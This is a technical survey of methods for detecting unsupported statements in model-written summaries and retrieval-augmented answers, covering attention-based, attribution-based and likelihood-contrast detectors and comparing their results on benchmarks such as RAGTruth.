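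The results for likelihood contrast seem hard to reconcile with those for CoCo. On the 235 summaries in QAGS-CNN/DM, CoCo reached a correlation of 0.55 even when it masked the whole article, while Δ₁ reached only 0.12. Unlike Δ₁, CoCo used a model trained to summarize news, counted only important words and subtracted probabilities without taking logarithms. Neither study tested which of these differences mattered. The effect of removing the source evidently depends on such choices, so a good result with one version doesn't mean another will work.

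Jia and colleagues also compared types of error. Δ₁ and Δ₂ were best at detecting a group of errors that includes statements from outside the article, while Δ₃ was better at finding errors about who did what or how statements relate to each other. These results fit the distinction between failure to read and misuse, and test it more directly than Onyshchuk and colleagues' do. But the evidence is thin, because each comparison used only 50 faulty summaries per error type from CNN/DailyMail and 10 from XSum.

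CoCo and FFLM usually score a whole summary, so a reader can't tell from the score which sentence to distrust. Bouke has since tested likelihood contrast on single sentences, including some from meeting summaries, as described in a later section.

### Why do long summaries get worse near the end?

Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, found that language models make more unsupported statements towards the end of long summaries. This resembles a result from translation, where the source's share of each prediction falls as the output grows. A model writing a long summary may gradually rely less on the document and more on the text it has already written.

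Yang and colleagues had four language models summarize Wikipedia texts of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens and divided each summary into five equal parts. Another model broke the sentences into small factual claims. A verifier scored how well each part of the source supported each claim, from 0 to 1, and kept the highest score for each claim.

When Llama 3.1 8B summarized the longest texts, the average score was between 0.74 and 0.79 in the first four fifths of the summary and 0.67 in the last. The end was also usually the least faithful part when the same model summarized scientific papers, medical papers and government reports. GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5 7B showed a similar decline on Wikipedia texts, but Mistral 7B often did not. The paper attributes the same set of scores to Llama in the main text and to GPT-4o mini in the appendix, so the two models' exact scores are uncertain, but the appendix shows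 the decline for both.

Scores for human-written summaries of news articles dipped in the middle and recovered, whereas Llama's fell below 0.6 at the end, so the decline is not inevitable in summaries. Part of it may come from the scoring method, which compares each claim with one part of the source at a time. Models often end with a general statement that combines several parts of a document, and such a statement could score poorly even if the document as a whole supports it.

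Yang and colleagues looked for a cause by comparing attention in Llama, which showed the decline, with attention in Mistral, which mostly did not. Llama's average attention was nearly four times higher for the last sentence of the summary than for the first or middle one, while Mistral's was similar for all three. They interpret Llama's pattern as growing attention to text the model has already written.

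*Correcting Visual Blur Induced by Attention Distraction to Reduce Hallucinations* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models that describe images. The models attended less to the image as their answers grew longer, and the paper links this decline to hallucination.

Neither finding shows that falling source contribution causes the errors. Both concern attention weights, which can differ greatly from contributions. The summary study compared only two models, which differ in many other ways. Even a decline in source contribution itself would not be enough evidence, since it also occurs in sound translations. To support the hypothesis, researchers would have to show that the source contributes less to unsupported sentences than to supported ones at the same point in a summary.

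An attempt to reduce the errors provides some evidence against the hypothesis. AdaCAD uses likelihood contrast during writing to favour words that the source makes more likely. In a test with Llama and texts of 7,000 tokens, it raised the scores for each of the first four fifths of the summary, from 0.73–0.75 to 0.77–0.82, but the last fifth stayed at 0.64. If too little influence from the source were the main problem, strengthening that influence should have helped most at the end.

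Dividing the document into sections, summarizing each one and merging the results worked better, raising the score of the last fifth to 0.75. But this shortens both the text the model reads and the text it writes at each step, so we can't tell from the improvement whether long inputs or long outputs had caused the errors.

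## Can a model's internals show whether an answer came from the retrieved documents?

A model's internals can only partly show whether an answer came from the retrieved documents. Several detectors use a language model's attention and intermediate predictions to estimate how much an answer relied on those documents. They detect ungrounded answers better than chance, and usually better than the model's own uncertainty does. However, researchers have tuned and scored them on whether the documents support an answer, not whether the model drew the answer from them. Most of the detectors also have to be refitted for each new model.

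### Parametric knowledge as a third contributor

In *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), a system searches a collection of documents for passages related to the user's question and adds them to the prompt, and a language model uses them to write an answer. The passages can supply facts the model never learned, but models still sometimes make statements that the passages contradict or do not support. In *ReDeEP*, Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) studied such errors in cases where the retrieved passages were accurate and relevant, so the errors came from the model rather than the search.

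A model that answers a question about a well-known subject can draw on its parametric knowledge as well as the source and the prefix. ALTI+ and layerwise relevance propagation do not account for parametric knowledge.

Newer methods look for parametric knowledge in the model's feed-forward blocks. An attention block adds information from other tokens, which may belong to a retrieved passage, whereas a feed-forward block uses only its input vector and its own weights. Earlier research found that these weights store facts, so Sun and colleagues treat what a feed-forward block adds as parametric knowledge. This is a rough approximation, because the block may also be processing information that attention has just brought in from a passage.

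Researchers use the *logit lens* to see what a block added. It takes a vector from the middle of the model and applies the model's last step, which turns a vector into word probabilities. The result is the prediction the model would make if it stopped at that layer. If the probability of "Paris" is 0.1 before a feed-forward block and 0.6 after it, the block evidently pushed the model towards "Paris".

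### The RAGTruth benchmark

Researchers have tested most of these detectors on RAGTruth, a collection of answers with hallucinated spans marked by human annotators. The labels distinguish statements that contradict the documents from statements that have no basis in them. *LUMINA* (Yeh, Li and Mallick, 2025) reports that RAGTruth has 15,090 answers for training and 2,700 for testing, written by six language models, which gives 450 test answers per model.

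The answers come from three tasks: question answering, news summarization, and "data-to-text" writing, in which the model describes something, such as a restaurant, from structured data. Most people would call only the first retrieval-augmented generation, but in all three the model should rely on the text it was given.

Most studies ignore the marked spans and score a detector only on whether it identifies answers that contain any hallucination. The results that Yeh and colleagues report imply that hallucinations appear in 50% of the RAGTruth test answers from Llama 2 7B, 46% of those from Llama 2 13B and 56% of those from Mistral 7B. These are small models from 2023, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems.

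Pooling the three tasks can make a detector look better than it is. If models hallucinate more often in one task than in another, a detector improves its results by giving higher scores to everything from that task. Yeh and colleagues found that the typical score varies by task, and they recommend evaluating each task separately.

### Attention on the documents and on the answer

The simplest approach compares how much attention a model pays to the documents with how much it pays to its own answer so far. Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, calculate a *lookback ratio* for every attention head at every step:

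LR = A(context) / (A(context) + A(new))

A(context) is the average attention weight on a token of the prompt, and A(new) is the average weight on a token that the model has already written. Suppose an attention head places 0.6 of its attention on 100 context tokens and 0.4 on 10 new ones. The averages are 0.006 and 0.04, so the ratio A(context)/(A(context) + A(new)) is 0.006/0.046 = 0.13, even though most of the attention went to the context. If the answer grows to 50 tokens with the same split of attention, the ratio rises to 0.43. A single ratio is therefore hard to interpret, and it doesn't measure what share of the prediction came from the source.

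Lookback Lens leaves the interpretation to a classifier. Llama 2 7B has 1,024 attention heads, so each token has 1,024 ratios. The method averages them over a stretch of text and feeds them to a logistic regression, which gives each head a weight and adds up the results:

P(sound) = σ(w · v̄ + b)

Here v̄ is the list of averaged ratios, w holds the learned weights, b is a constant, and σ converts the sum into a probability.

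The weights have to come from labelled examples. Chuang and colleagues had Llama 2 7B write 1,000 summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles and answer 2,655 questions. For each question, the model received the document containing the answer, placed between two irrelevant ones. GPT-4o then marked the hallucinated spans. People checked small samples and agreed with GPT-4o on 97% of the summaries and 94% of the answers.

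The classifier did well on the task it was trained for. On spans that were either entirely hallucinated or entirely sound, it reached an AUC of 0.912 for question answering and 0.888 for summaries. In practice nobody knows in advance where a hallucination begins and ends, but with fixed windows of eight tokens, which can mix sound and hallucinated words, the AUC was still 0.871 for question answering and 0.853 for summaries.

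In the learned weights, a low lookback ratio, meaning less attention to the documents, was a sign of hallucination for some heads and of a sound answer for others. Chuang and colleagues suggest that the second kind of head keeps the answer consistent with itself and so needs to attend to what the model has already written. The classifier needed both kinds. It did almost as well with the 100 most heavily weighted heads as with all 1,024, but clearly worse with 100 heads of only one kind.

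Lookback Lens can also guide text generation. At each step the model proposes eight continuations of eight tokens each, and the system keeps the one that the detector rates best. This reduced the number of summaries with hallucinations from 510 to 414 out of 1,000 summaries of XSum articles. In one case, ordinary decoding produced a sum of money, "$100m (£64m)", that was not in the article, and the detector gave low ratings to the continuations that contained hallucinations. An external entailment model trained on about 731,000 examples chose among the continuations equally well.

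AggTruth, a related detector, drops the comparison with the model's own output and aggregates only the attention on the passage.

### Weighing the documents against stored knowledge

Attention weights show which tokens a model attended to, but not what its feed-forward blocks added. ReDeEP measures both. For a given attention head, its *external context score* averages the last-layer vectors of the 10% of context tokens that the head attended to most. The score is the cosine similarity between this average and the new token's vector, so a high score means that the new token resembles what the head attended to. The *parametric knowledge score* measures how much a feed-forward block changes the prediction, using the logit lens to read the prediction before and after the block.

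Sun and colleagues first compared the sound and hallucinated answers that Llama 2 7B gave in RAGTruth. The context score was higher for the sound answers in 1,006 of the 1,024 attention heads. The heads whose scores were most closely linked to hallucination tended to be *copying heads*, which pass on the tokens they attend to, although the correlation was moderate (0.41 to 0.46). In the later layers, the parametric score was higher for the hallucinated answers.

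The detector subtracts one score from the other:

H(r) = (1/|r|) Σₜ [α Σ P(t, l) − β Σ E(t, l, h)]

Here r is the answer, P is the parametric score at layer l, and E is the context score of head h in layer l. The inner sums cover only a few selected layers and heads, and α and β set the balance between the two scores. A high H suggests that the answer may be ungrounded.

Tests of each score alone show that the context score accounts for most of ReDeEP's ability to detect ungrounded text. The table gives the AUC on RAGTruth for the version of ReDeEP that scores token by token.

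| Score | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parametric knowledge only | 0.695 | 0.721 | 0.610 |
| External context only | 0.723 | 0.804 | 0.734 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.818 | 0.752 |

Adding the parametric score raised the AUC by less than 0.02 for each model. It helped more in a second version, which divides the documents and the answer into chunks. There, it raised the AUC for Llama 2 13B from 0.723 with the context score alone to 0.824 with both scores.

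The chunk version measures something slightly different. It finds the chunk of the documents that received the most attention, then uses a separate embedding model to compare that chunk's meaning with the answer's. An answer can be similar to a chunk even if the model didn't use the chunk to write it, so this part of the score is closer to a test of whether the chunk supports the answer than of whether the model used the chunk.

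Sun and colleagues tested whether the selected parts of the model cause hallucinations by replacing the attention of 32 copying heads with random values and, separately, amplifying the output of five feed-forward blocks tenfold. Both changes made sound answers less likely, and had a larger effect than the same changes to neighbouring heads and blocks. This is good evidence that the model needs these parts to write sound answers. It is weaker evidence about natural hallucinations, because a tenfold amplification is far outside normal operation.

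Another of their experiments is a problem for any method that relies on attention alone. They took hallucinated answers by Llama 2 7B and found the part of the document that received the most attention while the model wrote the hallucinated words. GPT-4o classified that part as the relevant one in 77.5% of cases. The model had usually attended to the right passage and then failed to use it, which resembles the errors in summaries where a model misuses a passage it has clearly read.

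ReDeEP has no classifier to train, but it needs labelled examples to select the heads, the layers and the balance between the scores. The best settings differ a great deal between datasets. For Llama 3 8B, the token version used feed-forward blocks from 30 layers on RAGTruth and from only one layer on the smaller Dolly (AC) dataset. The model has only 32 layers, so the RAGTruth setting is hard to reconcile with the idea that a few late layers inject too much stored knowledge.

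### Measuring both signals without choosing heads

Yeh and colleagues designed LUMINA to address this tuning problem. It keeps the idea of two opposing signals but measures each without requiring a choice of heads or layers.

For the use of the documents, they compare the model's prediction for the next token when it has the retrieved documents with its prediction when it has random ones. If the retrieved documents matter, the prediction should change. They measure the change by *maximum mean discrepancy*, which takes the meaning of the tokens into account:

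MMD²(P, Q) = E[k(A, A′)] + E[k(B, B′)] − 2E[k(A, B)]

P and Q are the two predictions, A and A′ are tokens drawn from P, B and B′ are tokens drawn from Q, and k is the similarity of two tokens' vectors on a scale from 0 to 1, calculated as ½(1 + cosine similarity). If the model is certain of one token with the retrieved documents and certain of another with the random ones, the formula reduces to 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two tokens. Near-synonyms with a cosine similarity of 0.8 therefore score only 0.2, while unrelated words with a cosine similarity of 0 score 1.

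For stored knowledge, LUMINA measures how late in the network the final prediction takes shape. The assumption is that a prediction which is still changing in the last layers is one to which the model is adding its own information. The score, called the *information processing rate*, is

R = Σₗ (1 − min(pₗ/p, 1)) · l / Σₗ (l/Hₗ)

Here p is the final probability of the top-ranked token, pₗ is the probability the logit lens gives for it at layer l, and Hₗ is the entropy (uncertainty) of the whole prediction at that layer. If p is 0.8 and pₗ at layer 20 is 0.2, that layer adds (1 − 0.2/0.8) × 20 = 15 to the numerator. If pₗ were already 0.8, the layer would add nothing. Multiplying by l gives late changes more weight, and the denominator adjusts for how uncertain the intermediate predictions were.

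The hallucination score for each token is λR − (1 − λ)MMD², and an answer's score is the average over its tokens. Yeh and colleagues set λ to 0.5 for every model and dataset, so the method uses no labelled examples.

They also tested directly whether the two scores measure what they are supposed to, which Sun and colleagues had not done. If so, removing the retrieved documents should lower the document score and raise the stored-knowledge score. The document score should also be higher for summaries than for question answering, and the stored-knowledge score should be higher for data-to-text writing than for summaries. All four predictions held for all four models.

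Each of these tests used more than 65,000 tokens, so even a tiny difference would be statistically significant. For Mistral 7B, the difference between summaries and question answering had a t-statistic of 6.2, or only about 0.05 standard deviations if the two groups were of similar size. The comparisons with and without documents gave much larger differences. They show that the scores change on average when documents are present, but they don't show where a particular answer came from.

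On RAGTruth, LUMINA had a higher AUC than ReDeEP for three of four models and nearly the same AUC for Llama 3 8B. The gap was much larger on HalluRAG, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, where LUMINA's AUC was 0.915 to 0.990 and ReDeEP's was 0.677 to 0.787. But judging by Yeh and colleagues' figures, HalluRAG contributed only 79 answers per model, of which 10 to 20 were hallucinated, so a handful of cases can change these scores considerably. The average entropy of the model's predictions, a simple measure of its uncertainty, also did well on HalluRAG, with an AUC of 0.910 for Llama 2 7B and 0.919 for Mistral 7B.

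LUMINA often worked about as well when the scores were calculated by a different model from the one that wrote the answer. For answers written by Llama 3 8B, Llama 2 7B was at least as good a detector as Llama 3 8B itself. This makes the method usable on text from closed models such as GPT-4, but it also undermines the explanation of why the method works. Llama 2's internals can't reveal what Llama 3 relied on, so part of the signal must come from how well the answer's wording fits the documents.

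Averaging causes problems here, as it did in translation. Yeh and colleagues had GPT-5 classify why LUMINA missed 50 hallucinated answers. In 64% of cases, the answer was a mostly grounded summary, so the hallucinated part had little effect on the average. Wrong labels in RAGTruth accounted for another 16%.

### Dividing a word's probability among seven contributors

ReDeEP and LUMINA set the documents against stored knowledge and leave out everything else. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *TPA*, divide the probability of each token among seven contributors:

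- the retrieved documents;
- the user's question;
- the earlier tokens of the answer;
- the most recent token;
- the feed-forward blocks;
- the final normalization, which rescales the last vector before the model makes its prediction;
- the starting vector of the most recent token, before any layer has changed it.

The method reads the token's probability from the vector before and after every block, in the manner of the logit lens, and credits the block with the difference. Adding up all the differences gives the final probability exactly:

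p(y) = Δ(start) + Σₗ [Δ(attention, l) + Δ(feed-forward, l)] + Δ(normalization)

It then divides the attention blocks' credit among tokens. It gives each head a share based on how much the head raised the token's score, then splits that share among the documents, the question, the earlier answer and the latest token in proportion to the head's attention weights.

In a toy model with one layer and one attention head, the reading for the next word might be 0 at the start, 0.5 after attention, 0.7 after the feed-forward block and 0.9 after normalization. The feed-forward block and the normalization each contribute 0.2. Attention contributes 0.5, which is divided in proportion to where the head placed its attention. If it placed 60% on the documents, 10% on the question, 20% on the earlier answer and 10% on the latest token, their contributions are 0.30, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.05. The seven contributions,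 including the starting value of 0, add up to 0.9.

TPA's total would be exact even if every intermediate reading were meaningless, because those readings cancel out in the sum. Voita and colleagues' method had a similar limitation, since its shares add up by design but still depend on a convention. TPA also uses attention weights for the last step, although a large weight does not always mean a large contribution.

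Lu and colleagues point out that a large contribution from the feed-forward blocks is normal for a word like "the" but suspicious for a name. So instead of using the documents' share as a score, they average the seven contributions separately for each of 18 parts of speech, such as nouns, verbs and numerals, which gives 126 numbers per answer. They then train a set of decision-tree classifiers to recognize which combinations of these numbers indicate a hallucination.

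The signals these classifiers use vary from model to model. In Llama 2 7B, a large contribution of the final normalization to numerals was a strong sign of hallucination, but in Llama 2 13B it was a sign of a sound answer. The documents' contribution to nouns was among the most useful features for the Llama 2 models and Mistral 7B, while for Llama 3 8B the documents' contribution to prepositions and similar words ranked highest. Lu and colleagues conclude that no single pattern indicates hallucination in all models, and that a detector has to be trained for each model.

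### What does training add?

Scores from different studies are often not comparable, because the studies use different test sets or because some classify whole answers and others classify single tokens. The table below gives AUCs for detectors that were all tested on whole answers from RAGTruth's official test set. Yeh and colleagues ran the first four, and the last row comes from Lu and colleagues.

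| Detector | Use of labelled examples | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average entropy | None | 0.696 | 0.768 | 0.761 |
| LUMINA | None | 0.765 | 0.857 | 0.769 |
| ReDeEP | To choose settings | 0.727 | 0.806 | 0.762 |
| Classifier on the model's internal vectors | To train | 0.651 | 0.834 | 0.807 |
| TPA | To train | 0.787 | 0.868 | 0.910 |

Without training, contribution scores improve on plain uncertainty by 0.07 to 0.09 for the Llama 2 models and by almost nothing for Mistral 7B. Training adds 0.14 for Mistral 7B but only 0.01 to 0.02 for the Llama 2 models, a gain that could be due to chance in a test of 450 answers. How much each step helps therefore depends on the model, and none of these studies explains why.

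TPA's advantage may come partly from information other than how much the documents contributed. Its seven contributions add up to the token's probability, so the classifier also has access to the model's confidence, which is a useful signal by itself. Grouping by part of speech may also help the classifier identify the task, since a restaurant description probably contains a different mix of nouns and numerals from a news summary.

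Lu and colleagues tested how much the grouping matters by training the same kind of classifier on the seven plain averages. They measured F1, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect detector. On RAGTruth, grouping by part of speech raised F1 from 0.706 to 0.724 for Llama 2 7B, from 0.751 to 0.798 for Llama 2 13B, and from 0.849 to 0.870 for Mistral 7B. The seven averages therefore contain most of the information, at least when a trained classifier weighs them.

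The grouping made a much larger difference on Dolly (AC), where it raised the F1 score for Llama 2 13B from 0.583 to 0.808. That collection has only 100 examples, too few for firm conclusions about a classifier with 126 inputs.

The detectors also differ in speed. Yeh and colleagues measured 0.69 seconds per answer for LUMINA and 0.86 for ReDeEP with Llama 2 7B. TPA took about 20 seconds per answer in Lu and colleagues' implementation, which processed one token at a time to save memory.

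### New tasks and new models

A detector is of limited use if it has to be refitted for each new kind of text or model. Chuang and colleagues tested whether Lookback Lens transfers between kinds of text by training it on question answering and applying it to summaries, and the other way round. They compared it with a classifier that used the vectors from the model's 28th layer instead of attention. The table gives the AUC.

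| Test | Lookback Lens, clean spans | Lookback Lens, eight-token windows | Layer 28, clean spans | Layer 28, eight-token windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, after training on questions | 0.912 | 0.871 | 0.914 | 0.973 |
| Summaries, after training on questions | 0.853 | 0.661 | 0.836 | 0.577 |
| Summaries, after training on summaries | 0.888 | 0.853 | 0.833 | 0.952 |
| Questions, after training on summaries | 0.820 | 0.660 | 0.847 | 0.588 |

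Both detectors carried over well with clean spans. With eight-token windows, which are closer to real use, Lookback Lens's AUC fell by about 0.2 to 0.66, and the layer-28 classifier fell from nearly perfect to little better than guessing. Attention ratios are evidently less tied to the subject matter than the model's internal vectors, but an AUC of 0.66 is still a weak basis for warning a user.

Moving a detector to a new model is harder, because the numbering of attention heads has no fixed meaning across models. The number of heads can also differ. Llama 2 13B has 1,600 and the 7B version has 1,024. Chuang and colleagues ran both models on the same texts and fitted a formula that predicts the smaller model's ratios from the larger one's. Using this formula, a detector trained on the 7B model's answers to questions reached an AUC of 0.806 on the 13B model's answers, compared with 0.933 for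 a detector trained on the 13B model. Both figures are for clean spans. When the task changed as well, the transferred detector scored 0.735 and 0.782. The two models are closely related, so transfer between them should be relatively easy.

*LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026) found almost no correlation between the lookback features of two less closely related models, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, which both have 32 layers of 32 heads. For the same hallucinated token, the correlation between heads in the same position was 0.04. One head in layer 30 had nearly the highest possible value in Llama and almost zero in Mistral.

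Their detector, LEMON, avoids the problem by using a neural network whose result doesn't depend on the order of the heads within a layer. Reordering those heads, together with the weights that combine them, leaves the layer's output unchanged, so a detector meant to work on many models shouldn't depend on the order either. LEMON represents the text as a graph in which each token is a node and the attention between two tokens is a connection. The network passes information along these connections. LEMON also receives the probability the model gave to each token.

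Bar-Shalom and colleagues trained LEMON on RAGTruth answers from five models and tested it on a sixth, holding out each of the six models once. RAGTruth does not cover all six, so another language model labelled the answers from the rest. The AUCs below are for detecting hallucinated tokens and are not comparable with those for whole answers.

| Detector | Average AUC on an unseen model |
|---|---|
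| LEMON | 0.694 |
| LEMON without token probabilities | 0.656 |
| LEMON without attention, using only token probabilities | 0.645 |
| Token probability | 0.598 |
| Lookback Lens, after matching the heads | 0.571 |
| Lookback Lens | 0.515 |
| Classifier on the model's internal vectors | 0.514 |
| CHARM | 0.481 |

Lookback Lens, the classifier on internal vectors and CHARM were no better than guessing on a model they were not trained on. CHARM is an earlier detector that, like LEMON, treats attention as a graph, but it ignores the order of the heads. LEMON's design clearly matters, and some attention patterns that go with hallucination seem to recur across models.

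LEMON also used token probabilities, however. The version that used only those reached 0.645, so attention added about 0.05. The six models were two each from Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, so the training set always included another model from the same family as the unseen one. LEMON did best on the two Llama 2 models, at about 0.75, and scored between 0.65 and 0.69 on the others.

LEMON produces a score as each token appears, so a system could stop an answer as soon as a hallucination becomes likely. In a test with Llama 2 13B, it slowed generation by only 6% to 8%.

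Bar-Shalom and colleagues then applied the trained detectors, unchanged, to ten other models that had answered general-knowledge questions. LEMON's performance barely dropped, with an average AUC of 0.677 compared with 0.538 for token probability. But the models in this test received no documents and had to answer from memory, so LEMON can't have been detecting a failure to rely on a source. Its success on RAGTruth may therefore depend partly on general signs that a model is making something up, which would also appear without documents.

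## What does removing the retrieved text reveal, and do verifiers do better?

Removing the retrieved text shows how much that text raised the probability of an answer's words. Unsupported sentences tend to depend on it less, so this method detects them better than chance without any training. The best verifiers are clearly more accurate, and one of them takes little more compute to run. But the removal method needs only word probabilities, so it doesn't need refitting for each new model, unlike the detectors in the previous section.

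### Scoring a fixed answer

The answer stays the same throughout. A language model, the *scorer*, reads it under different conditions and calculates how likely its words are. Bouke uses this procedure:

1. Divide the retrieved text into passages and the answer into sentences.
2. Score the answer after the question and all the passages.
3. Score it again after the question alone.
4. Remove one passage at a time and score the answer with the rest.
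5. Average the changes in log-probability over the tokens of each sentence.

With K passages, this takes K + 2 scoring runs. Steps 2 and 3 give the likelihood contrast described earlier, averaged over one sentence instead of a whole output.

Step 4 gives the largest *leave-one-out drop*, where the sum covers the tokens of the sentence s, c is all the retrieved text and c∖dₖ is the retrieved text without passage k:

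drop(s) = maxₖ (1/|s|) Σ [log p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, c) − log p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, c∖dₖ)]

The passage that produces the largest drop is also the method's best guess at where the sentence's support lies.

Suppose a system answers a question about a museum with two sentences, "The museum opened in 1987" and "It is popular with families." Passage 1 gives the opening year, passage 2 gives the ticket prices, and passage 3 gives the address. None of them mentions families. The table shows made-up log-probabilities, averaged over the tokens of each sentence.

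| Retrieved text | "The museum opened in 1987" | "It is popular with families" |
|---|---|---|
| All three passages | −0.7 | −0.8 |
| None | −2.8 | −1.0 |
| Without passage 1 | −2.5 | −0.9 |
| Without passage 2 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Without passage 3 | −0.7 | −0.7 |

With all the passages in place, the scorer gives the two sentences almost the same likelihood, so sequence log-probability would barely distinguish them. The contrast separates them clearly, at −0.7 − (−2.8) = 2.1 for the first sentence and only 0.2 for the second. The largest drop is 1.8 for the first sentence, when passage 1 is removed, and 0.1 for the second. Flagging sentences with a contrast below 0.5 would catch only the sentence about families.

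Removing one passage at a time can detect support that only that passage provides, but it can miss support that several passages share. If passage 3 also gave the opening year, removing either passage alone might change little, but removing all the retrieved passages would still lower the first sentence's log-probability by about 2.1.

### ConSens: one score for the whole answer

Vankov, Ivanov and colleagues (2025), in *ConSens*, used the contrast to score complete answers. Their formula uses *perplexity*, which for a single word is 1 divided by its probability. They average it over the words of the answer, once with the retrieved text (P_C) and once without it (P_E). The score is

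ConSens = 2/(1 + e⁻ʳ) − 1, where r = log(P_E/P_C)

which simplifies to (P_E − P_C)/(P_E + P_C). It is close to 1 if the text makes the answer much more likely, 0 if it makes no difference and negative if it makes the answer less likely.

In one example, the question is what David Baker is known for, and the answer calls him "a biochemist and computational biologist". ConSens ignores words that also appear in the question and grammatical words such as "and", which leaves three words. Their average perplexity is about 3,978 without text and 186 after a sentence about Baker's work on protein design, so the score is 3,792/4,164 = 0.91. After a sentence about an English footballer called David Baker, the score is −0.94, so a text that contradicts an answer can push the score well below zero.

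Vankov and colleagues tested the score in three ways. First, they compared answers ChatGPT wrote using a Wikipedia excerpt with answers it wrote from memory. Second, for 657 questions about biomedical abstracts, they compared the score with the full abstract to the score after deleting the two sentences the question was based on. Third, they supplied three abstracts and removed each in turn. The table gives the score's AUC and the results for two other methods: a GPT-4 Turbo judge that checked an answer's main points against the text, and a simple measure of similarity between the answer and the text.

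| Comparison | ConSens | GPT-4 Turbo judge | Text similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers written with and without the source | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| Full abstract and abstract without key sentences | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Three abstracts, with and without the right one | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.76 |

The scores are high, but the tests favour the method, just as weakened cross-attention favoured ALTI+ in translation. The second and third tests remove the relevant text, and the score measures the effect of removing text. In the first test, the writer of the ungrounded answers had no source. None of the three tests included typical retrieval-augmented answers, which mix grounded sentences with an occasional invention.

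### ContextCite and the cost of removing passages

ContextCite, by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, has a different purpose. It identifies the parts of the source, if any, that led to a statement. If the model wrote the statement from memory, no part should receive credit for it. Removing each part separately can be slow, because a Wikipedia article may have a hundred sentences and each one requires another run of the model. ContextCite instead removes random subsets:

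1. Choose a random selection of source sentences to keep, and calculate the probability p of the original statement.
2. Convert this probability to log(p/(1 − p)), which has no upper or lower limit.
3. Repeat with other random selections.
4. Fit a linear formula that predicts the converted probability from which sentences were present.

Each source sentence's weight in the formula is its attribution score. The fitting method, LASSO, sets most weights to zero, which suits the task because a statement usually depends on only a few source sentences. In one example with 98 source sentences, 32 random removals were enough.

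A linear formula assumes that the effects of different sentences add up. It fits poorly when two sentences contain the same fact, because removing one matters only if the other is removed too.

*AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) can make leave-one-out scoring more than 300 times faster by combining three shortcuts. It reuses calculations for the text before the removed part, checks whole paragraphs before single sentences, and replaces the large model with a smaller one from the same family. The scores of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model correlated at 0.94 with those of an 8-billion-parameter relative and at 0.88 with those of a 1-billion-parameter one. A small model can therefore approximate a large one's scores fairly well, at least within a family.

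Attribution scores can narrow down which passages to check, though they don't measure whether a passage supports a statement. Cohen-Wang and colleagues had a model check its own answers using only the passages that ContextCite ranked highest. The model identified its mistakes substantially better than when it was given the whole source.

### Does the contrast find unsupported sentences?

Bouke tested the likelihood contrast on single sentences in October 2026, using three benchmarks:

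- RAGTruth, from which Bouke sampled 300 answers with hallucinations and 300 without.
- TofuEval, from which the study took 884 summaries of 50 meetings.
- *RAGBench* (2024), a collection for evaluating several parts of a retrieval system, including how relevant the retrieved text is and how closely the answer follows it. Bouke used 598 answers from six subject areas.

Six scorers from four model families processed the RAGTruth answers. They ranged from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and only the largest, Qwen2.5-14B, also processed the other two collections. None of the six had generated any of the answers.

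Bouke assigned 60% of the source documents to development and 40% to testing, and kept all sentences about a document in the same set. Otherwise, a trained classifier could have done well by recognizing wording it had already seen. The contrast requires no training, so the development examples are used only to set a threshold, which isn't needed to compute the AUC.

On RAGTruth, the contrast between scores with and without the retrieved text had an AUC of 0.717 to 0.745, depending on the scorer. Perplexity with the source had an AUC of 0.597 to 0.666, and sentence length about 0.55. The smallest scorer did nearly as well as the largest, so getting most of the signal takes little compute.

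Scoring each sentence separately helped on all three benchmarks. The table shows the 14B scorer's results for this method and for giving every sentence the average contrast of its whole answer.

| Benchmark | AUC with the sentence's own contrast | AUC with the answer's average contrast |
|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | 0.745 | 0.690 |
| TofuEval | 0.700 | 0.668 |
| RAGBench | 0.603 | 0.535 |

The answer's average is similar to ConSens, but Bouke kept all the words and averaged logarithms. In the museum example, the average would be about 1.15, which doesn't show that one sentence is unsupported.

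Sentence scores also help decide whether an answer contains any hallucination. Judging each answer by its lowest-scoring sentence gave an AUC of 0.814 on RAGTruth and 0.697 on TofuEval, compared with 0.736 and 0.608 for the average. Averaging had hidden partial hallucinations in translation too.

Removing passages one by one added little to detection. A classifier using only the leave-one-out measures scored 0.733 on RAGTruth, less than the contrast alone, and one using all six removal measures scored 0.763. Adding perplexity and length raised this to 0.773. Two of the six measures compared the scorer's complete predictions before and after removal, instead of the probability of the actual words. They scored 0.65 and 0.61, worse than perplexity, possibly because a source changes the predictions whether it confirms or contradicts a sentence.

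The leave-one-out runs are mainly useful for suggesting which passage a reviewer should inspect. Three annotators examined the suggested passage for 120 grounded sentences and found that it fully supported 58% of them and at least partly supported 82.5%. In a larger sample of 556 sentences, a language model rated 88.1% as at least partly supported by the suggested passage, compared with 16.4% for a random passage from the same source.

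RAGBench was the hardest benchmark. Bouke's main explanation is that the scorer can often answer its questions from memory, so removing the source changes little. This can't be the whole reason, because the verifiers in the next table, which don't depend on removing the source, also did poorly there. The study cut sources off at 1,800 tokens, which may have removed the support for some sentences before any method was applied. This shortened about a quarter of the RAGBench cases and none of the TofuEval ones.

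On RAGTruth, the combined classifier scored 0.800 for question answering, 0.775 for summaries and 0.736 for descriptions written from structured data, so question answering itself was not the problem. The samples are too small to rank the three tasks.

### Comparison with verifiers

Bouke also ran several verifiers, which judge support directly, on the same sentences:

- An *entailment model*, trained on general examples of sentences that do or do not follow from one another.
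- AlignScore and MiniCheck, which are trained to check statements against documents.
- A language-model judge with 14 billion parameters. It receives a prompt for each sentence, and its probability of answering that the source supports the sentence serves as the score.

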